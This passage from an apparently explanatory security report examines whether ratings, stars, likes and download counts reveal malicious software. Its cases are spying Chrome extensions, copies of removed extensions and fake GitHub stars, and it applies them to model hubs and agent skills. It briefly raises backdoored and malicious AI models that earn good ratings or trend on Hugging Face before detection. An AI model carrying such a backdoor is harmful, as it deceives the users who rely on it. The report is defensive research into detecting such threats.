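Browser extensions are a closer parallel to models and skills. They are small programs, often written by strangers, that people choose from a store with ratings, comments and user counts. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, Aggarwal, Viswanath and colleagues (2016) looked for spying extensions among the 43,521 in the Chrome Web Store. They picked 1,217 candidates using clues such as file names and known tracking code, and three experts examined what these did when run. The experts confirmed that 218 sent personal information to outsiders for no reason related to their stated purpose. Most of these collected the user's browsing history.

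The 218 extensions had a median rating of 4.4 and 2.4 million installs in total. Their ratings and user numbers were distributed much like those of all other extensions in the store. Users had commented on 103 of them, but comments on only 12 mentioned suspicious behaviour.

Users who gave the browser extension "Pacman" good ratings may have been honest. The extension sent their browsing history away in the background, but it also had a button that opened the game, so someone who wanted the game had little reason to complain. A backdoored model could get good ratings for the same reason.

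Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether software could identify spying extensions from their ratings, reviews, user numbers and suspicious file names. About 17% of the extensions in the test were spying. Five of the six classifiers had a precision of 14–22%, little better than guessing, while the sixth, a neural network, reached 65%. Another neural network, which examined only the order of an extension's requests to the browser, had a precision of 90% and detected 93% of the spying extensions. These requests were a much better guide than popularity. Download counts also didn't consistently predict which ClawHub skills would stay listed.

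Web of Trust's ratings were also misleading in this case. Eight of the 29 domains that received the stolen data scored more than nine out of ten. Most people never knowingly visit such a domain, so they have no bad experience to report. Web of Trust's own extension, which had 140 million users, was later taken down for spying.

### Copies of extensions that Google had removed

Extensions similar to ones Google had already judged harmful often appeared in the Chrome store. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected 366,617 Chrome extensions over four years, along with Google's reasons for removing some of them. They grouped extensions that behaved alike and treated every extension in a group as infringing if Google had removed at least one.

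By this measure, 86% of about 101,000 infringing extensions were near-copies published after an earlier one that Google took down. The figure is an estimate, because the grouping software was right on only 83% of 220 test pairs. Similarity doesn't prove that an extension breaks the rules, since attackers sometimes copy legitimate software. Many of the extensions were clutter rather than malware. In the largest groups, 83% replaced the browser's new-tab page, typically with wallpaper.

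Infringing extensions stayed in the store for a median of 581 days, and those Google labelled as malware for a median of 282 days. The extensions Google removed had 802 million users in total, so having many users evidently didn't guarantee quick removal. Removed extensions had a median of 12 users, and infringing ones still in the store had a median of 17. This suggests that Google didn't favour popular extensions, but it can't show whether popularity distinguishes harmful extensions from harmless ones, because both groups were infringing.

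A library could make better use of a confirmed report by searching for similar items. One careful judgement could then cover hundreds of copies without a vote on each. Publishers' records could also help, since Moreno and colleagues found 663 publishers who still had infringing extensions in the store after Google had removed several of their other extensions.

### Bought popularity

Attackers can also buy popularity. On GitHub, people mark repositories they like with a star, and many developers use the number of stars to choose software. Sellers offer stars in batches, often of at least 50. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

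- accounts that starred one repository and then did almost nothing else
- groups of at least 50 accounts linked to at least ten repositories, each of which received stars from 25 or more of the group within 30 days

The researchers identified about six million suspected fake stars. Some were on genuinely popular projects, perhaps because the sellers wanted their accounts to look normal. The researchers therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if it had clearly benefited. It needed at least one month with more than 50 fake stars that made up over half of that month's total, and more than 10% of all its stars had to be fake. This left 18,617 repositories.

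By January 2025, 90% of these repositories had been deleted, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The gap is too large to be a coincidence, although deletion doesn't prove that the stars were fake. The method also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. One of the researchers works at Socket, which sells security alerts that use the method.

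Fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month but were concentrated in certain repositories. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues think most contained malware. Among the repositories still online, AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing.

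The fake stars attracted little lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the effect of fake stars was slightly negative. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, though the archive covers just five programming languages.

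Attackers may not need lasting attention. About 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, and Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours.

One GitHub repository that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. Someone, apparently a victim, had posted a warning on its discussion page, and a developer would have learned more from that message than from the stars.

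He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from active users and ignoring those from suspicious accounts. They also recommend using fake stars to decide which repositories to check for malware. Hugging Face could do the same with likes. A high count is weak evidence of whether a model is safe, but a sudden burst of likes from accounts with similar names is a good reason to investigate.

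### When a crowd's judgement helps

These cases suggest four conditions under which a crowd's judgement is useful.

| Condition | Phishing sites | Models | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can see the harm | Usually | Only if it appears in ordinary use | Sometimes, if they read the text and scripts |
| Many people judge independently | Partly, since a few people cast most votes | Rarely for new uploads | Unclear, because attackers inflate download counts |
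| People with a good record count for more | Yes on PhishTank | No sign of this for Hugging Face's likes | Not in ClawHub's February 2026 reporting rule |
| Opening many accounts is costly | No | No | Only slightly, because of ClawHub's minimum account age |

Having many judges doesn't make up for poor judgement. If 25 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. If 24 people copy the first, the 25 votes are no more reliable than one. PhishTank hides its vote count to discourage copying, whereas a hub that displays likes and downloads encourages it.

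New models also have few users to rate them, and most of the malicious models ModelShield detected had no recorded downloads yet. A malicious model may already have caused harm by the time it has enough users for a meaningful vote.

Weighting people by their track record works best when they have had many chances to build one. PyPI can do this with its trusted reporters because they regularly find malware, but an ordinary user of models may never come across any.

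It is difficult to make accounts harder to obtain without discouraging honest newcomers. Liu (2014), in *How to Steer Users Away from Unsafe Content*, instead tested a tool that let knowledgeable Facebook users warn their friends about unsafe content. In a laboratory study, the warnings usefully complemented other signals, and Liu argues that they can arrive before a large crowd has reached a verdict. It is much easier for an attacker to open 50 accounts than to get them all accepted as someone's friends. A company could apply the same idea by showing its developers which models their colleagues have checked.

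Crowds are most likely to help detect harm that anyone can recognise, such as hateful answers, a false description or a copied model card like that of Open-OSS/privacy-filter, though someone still has to look closely.
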